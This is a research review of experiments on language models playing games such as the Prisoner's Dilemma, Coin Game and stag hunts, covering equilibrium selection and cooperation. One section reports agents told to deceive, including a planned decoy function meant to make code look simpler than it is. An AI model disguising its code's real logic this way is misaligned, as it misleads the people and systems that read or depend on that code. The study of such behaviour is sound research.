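### How Kimi-K2 wrote its programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had Kimi-K2, an open-weight model from 2025, write Python programs for two games. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs played ten rounds with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating means collecting only coins of one's own colour.

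Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner defined three types of agent by their instructions:

- A payoff-maximizing agent should get the highest score it can and defend that score.
- A cooperative agent should also aim for a high score, but as cooperatively as possible. It should not deceive or harm its opponent, though it may defend itself against exploitation.
- A deceptive agent may mislead its opponent whenever that helps, including through the logic or appearance of its code.

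Each pair of agents went through ten cycles of writing and playing, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times.

1. The model received its objective, the rules, the history of earlier cycles and the opponent's previous program.
2. It described a strategy in words.
3. A second prompt asked it to turn the description into a Python function.
4. The two functions played a match. Each could read the other's current code as well as the moves so far.

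The programs relied on reading their opponents' code mainly in the first cycle. After that, the model mostly responded to opponents by rewriting its program between matches. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that acted as judge, classified only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The experiment therefore gives more evidence about how a model revises strategies than about programs like CliqueBot or DUPOC, which respond to the opponent's current code.

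The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents but did not substantially outperform them. In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simpler rule, but it left the decoy out of the program it submitted.

### Which types survived

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured the average payoff of each type against every other type and used the results in the replicator dynamics, where types with above-average payoffs become more common. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximizing type took over from every starting mixture. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable.

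They suggest that cooperative agents did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like tit for tat are effective and easy to write. The Coin Game requires reasoning about positions and timing, which is harder to express in a program. The programs fit this account, since they became simpler over the ten cycles of the Prisoner's Dilemma and more complex over most of the Coin Game. But the account doesn't explain why the deceptive population was stable, and the two games differ in too many ways for the comparison to test it.

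The two stable populations in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one cooperative and one deceptive, raise an equilibrium selection problem. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report that all types generally earned most against cooperative agents, so deceptive agents earned more against cooperative agents than against each other. A cooperative population is stable only if its members earn at least as much against each other as a deceptive newcomer earns against them. So the cooperative population payoff-dominates the deceptive one, provided that the general pattern holds for the payoffs in the evolutionary analysis. Stability alone doesn't show which of the two is risk-dominant.

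These are also equilibria among instructions, not programs. The evolutionary analysis counts an agent with deceptive instructions as deceptive even if it submits tit for tat because it finds nothing better.

### Why tit for tat is an uninformative choice

Tit for tat is a familiar strategy, but it is also the better choice by both payoff dominance and risk dominance when the alternative is to defect in every round. These are the total payoffs over ten rounds to the player who chooses the row:

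| | Opponent plays tit for tat | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

A player who switches alone from mutual tit for tat to constant defection loses 16, and one who switches alone from mutual defection to tit for tat loses 1. Tit for tat is therefore the better choice if the probability that the opponent chooses it is above 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used 50 rounds for their evolutionary payoffs, which lowers the threshold to about 1 per cent. A model would therefore choose tit for tat over constant defection whether it chose by payoff, safety or familiarity.

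Mutual tit for tat is not an equilibrium here, because the players know when the match will end. A program that plays tit for tat until the last round and then defects earns 32 against tit for tat instead of 30. A program that reads its opponent's code could detect and punish this plan, but Kimi-K2's programs had largely stopped reading code.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to the problem of incompatible CliqueBots. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After both had cooperated in a round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat as a fallback, which could produce the same behaviour even if the programs did not compare code.

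### Letting a model interpret the strategies

Players can also write their strategies in ordinary language and have a model work out what the strategies imply. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested nine such strategies. In each encounter, a model reads both players' strategies, and then one player either splits a sum equally or keeps all of it. Every player takes both roles.

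A strategy called Mirror shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, both sharing and both keeping everything are consistent outcomes. Two DUPOCs face the same circularity, which Löb's theorem resolves in favour of cooperation. For two Mirrors, the language model interpreting the strategies has to choose the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 decided that they would share, and when Glass repeated the exercise with two other 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both agreed.

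The language models selected an equilibrium here, but the reason is unclear. They may have selected it because its total payoff is higher, or because the wording of Mirror mentions sharing and not keeping. One could test this by rewriting Mirror as "keep everything if and only if the other player would keep everything", which is logically the same rule. If the models then concluded that both players would keep everything, the wording would be responsible. The programmer's choice between DUPOC and CupodBot similarly determines which outcome becomes self-fulfilling.

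### Stag hunts without programs

More researchers have studied how models choose moves directly than how they write programs to choose them. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in one-shot games without communication, with 12 to 30 trials per two-player game. They told each model that its counterpart was running the same model, and they rotated the action labels so that a preference for the first option would not look like coordination.

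On the scoring scale, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. In stag hunts, GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, scored between 0.86 and 1. Two older open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9. Model size did not predict success.

The same rate of hunting stag can produce very different scores, depending on the payoffs. If each player hunts stag 90 per cent of the time, the score would be 0.45 with the payoffs from Russell Cooper and colleagues' human experiment, but 0.83 in a milder stag hunt from *NetworkGames* (2025). High scores show that the models mostly reached the better equilibrium, but not how much risk they accepted to get there.

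In the *NetworkGames* stag hunt, players get 5 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they differ, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant. It is also risk-dominant, because a player needs to be only about 33 per cent confident that the other will hunt stag for it to be the better choice. Yet language-model agents with assigned personalities chose stag only 53 per cent of the time. Agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated significantly more than those with "thinking" personalities, so the wording of the instructions affected their choices even though the payoffs were the same.

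*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including coordination games. The models had similar coordination rates, between 0.62 and 0.85. These rates don't show how a model would choose between a safe equilibrium and one with higher payoffs in a single round, because they pool several games and the models played repeatedly and saw the history.

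The same models differed widely in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent. Affonso also found large changes between generations. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 per cent, so one model's results do not reliably predict its successor's.

Messages helped models coordinate, as they help people. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) covers repeated games played by open-weight models from the Qwen, Granite, Falcon and Gemma families. Both players chose the better-paying joint action in more rounds when they could communicate, an increase of 26 to 30 percentage points. In the stag hunt, Falcon and Gemma changed little because they already chose that action often without messages.

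### A game in which cooperation is risky

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, provides clearer evidence on how models respond to risk. Two agents each have to make a decision that contains a hidden hazard, which only the other agent can look up. Each agent either pays a cost to look up the other's hazard and warn them, or completes a local task for a sure reward. At a cost of 0.10, Malenfant's scoring rule gives these payoffs if both agents handle the later steps correctly:

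| | Agent 2 looks up the hazard | Agent 2 does the local task |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 looks up the hazard** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **Agent 1 does the local task** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt in which helping payoff-dominates but requires 90 per cent confidence that the other agent will also help. The confidence needed rises with the cost of looking up the hazard, from 70 per cent when the lookup is free to 100 per cent when it costs 0.15. Above 0.15, each agent does better on the local task whatever the other does, but two helpers still earn more than two local workers until the cost reaches 0.30.

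Malenfant ran 45 episodes at each cost of looking. At 0.15, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the hazard 98.9 per cent of the time, although an agent gained nothing by looking even if it was certain the other would help. It still looked 70 per cent of the time at 0.30, but only 4.4 per cent at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 100 per cent when looking was free to 45.6 per cent at 0.30 and 13.3 per cent at 0.40. Both models switched to the local task near the cost at which two helpers stop earning more than two local workers, as team reasoners would. Risk dominance doesn't describe their behaviour, because it favours the local task at every cost.

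Claude Fable 5 was much more cautious. It looked up the hazard 55.6 per cent of the time when this was free and 5.6 per cent when it cost 0.15. All three models date from 2026, so models of about the same age can differ in the equilibrium they favour. Muse Spark 1.1 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also helped less at higher costs, but many of their answers were invalid.

The description of the task may explain some of this. In a second experiment, Malenfant used a scripted partner, which removed any doubt about what the partner would do. Fable 5 looked up the hazard in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent. Both models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Their explanations sometimes mentioned protecting the other agent from the hazard. A tendency to prevent harm may lead a model to help, however it reasons about equilibria.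 Repeating the game with the same payoffs but no hazard would show how much this matters.

### What models know about their partner

A model that believes it is playing a copy of itself has a further reason to hunt stag. It may expect the copy to make the same choice, and so compare only the outcomes where their choices match. Stag is then the better choice, however risky it would be to hunt it alone. Sinishaw and colleagues told every model that its counterpart was the same model, so their results can't distinguish this reasoning from a general preference for the better equilibrium.

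Their other games suggest that copies tend to choose alike. When players gained by choosing different actions, several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome. This tendency can explain why copies match, but not why they choose stag over hare.

Experiments with other games confirm that the partner's stated identity can matter, though not always in the same direction. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 in a repeated game in which players contribute to a common pool. It compared how much the models contributed when told that they were playing themselves and when told that they were playing "another AI agent". Contributions changed for five or six of the nine combinations of prompts, and in one version GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 generally contributed less when told that they were playing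 themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these studies varies payoff, safety and familiarity independently in a choice between programs. A fairly simple experiment could do so. Each model would choose between the same two programs, one that cooperates with a copy of itself and one that always defects. Two cooperative programs would earn 1.5 each, and a defecting program would always earn 0.

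The experimenters would vary how much the cooperative program loses against the defecting one. If it loses 0.5, it is worth choosing when a player is at least 25 per cent confident that the other player will choose it too. A loss of 4.5 raises that threshold to 75 per cent. Payoff dominance selects cooperation in both cases, but risk dominance selects it only in the first.

To vary familiarity, they would present one program under its usual name and in its usual form, and disguise the other by replacing its names with meaningless strings. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used this kind of disguise when they tested whether models could predict the behaviour of 239 strategies. With step-by-step reasoning, Kimi-K2's accuracy fell only from 86.7 to 83.0 per cent, so a model could probably still understand the disguised program. The three explanations then make different predictions:

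| Loss from cooperating alone | Familiar program | Choice by payoff | Choice by safety | Choice by familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Cooperative | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 0.5 | Defecting | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| 4.5 | Cooperative | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| 4.5 | Defecting | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

The experimenters should also ask each model to estimate the probability that the other will cooperate. A model that cooperates at a loss of 4.5 may put that probability at 90 per cent, which would make cooperating a best response. If it cooperates with an estimate of only 50 per cent, its choice looks more like team reasoning. Finally, the experimenters should tell some models that they face a copy and others that they face a different model. If cooperation disappears with a different model, that would suggest reasoning about copies rather than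 a general preference for the payoff-dominant equilibrium.
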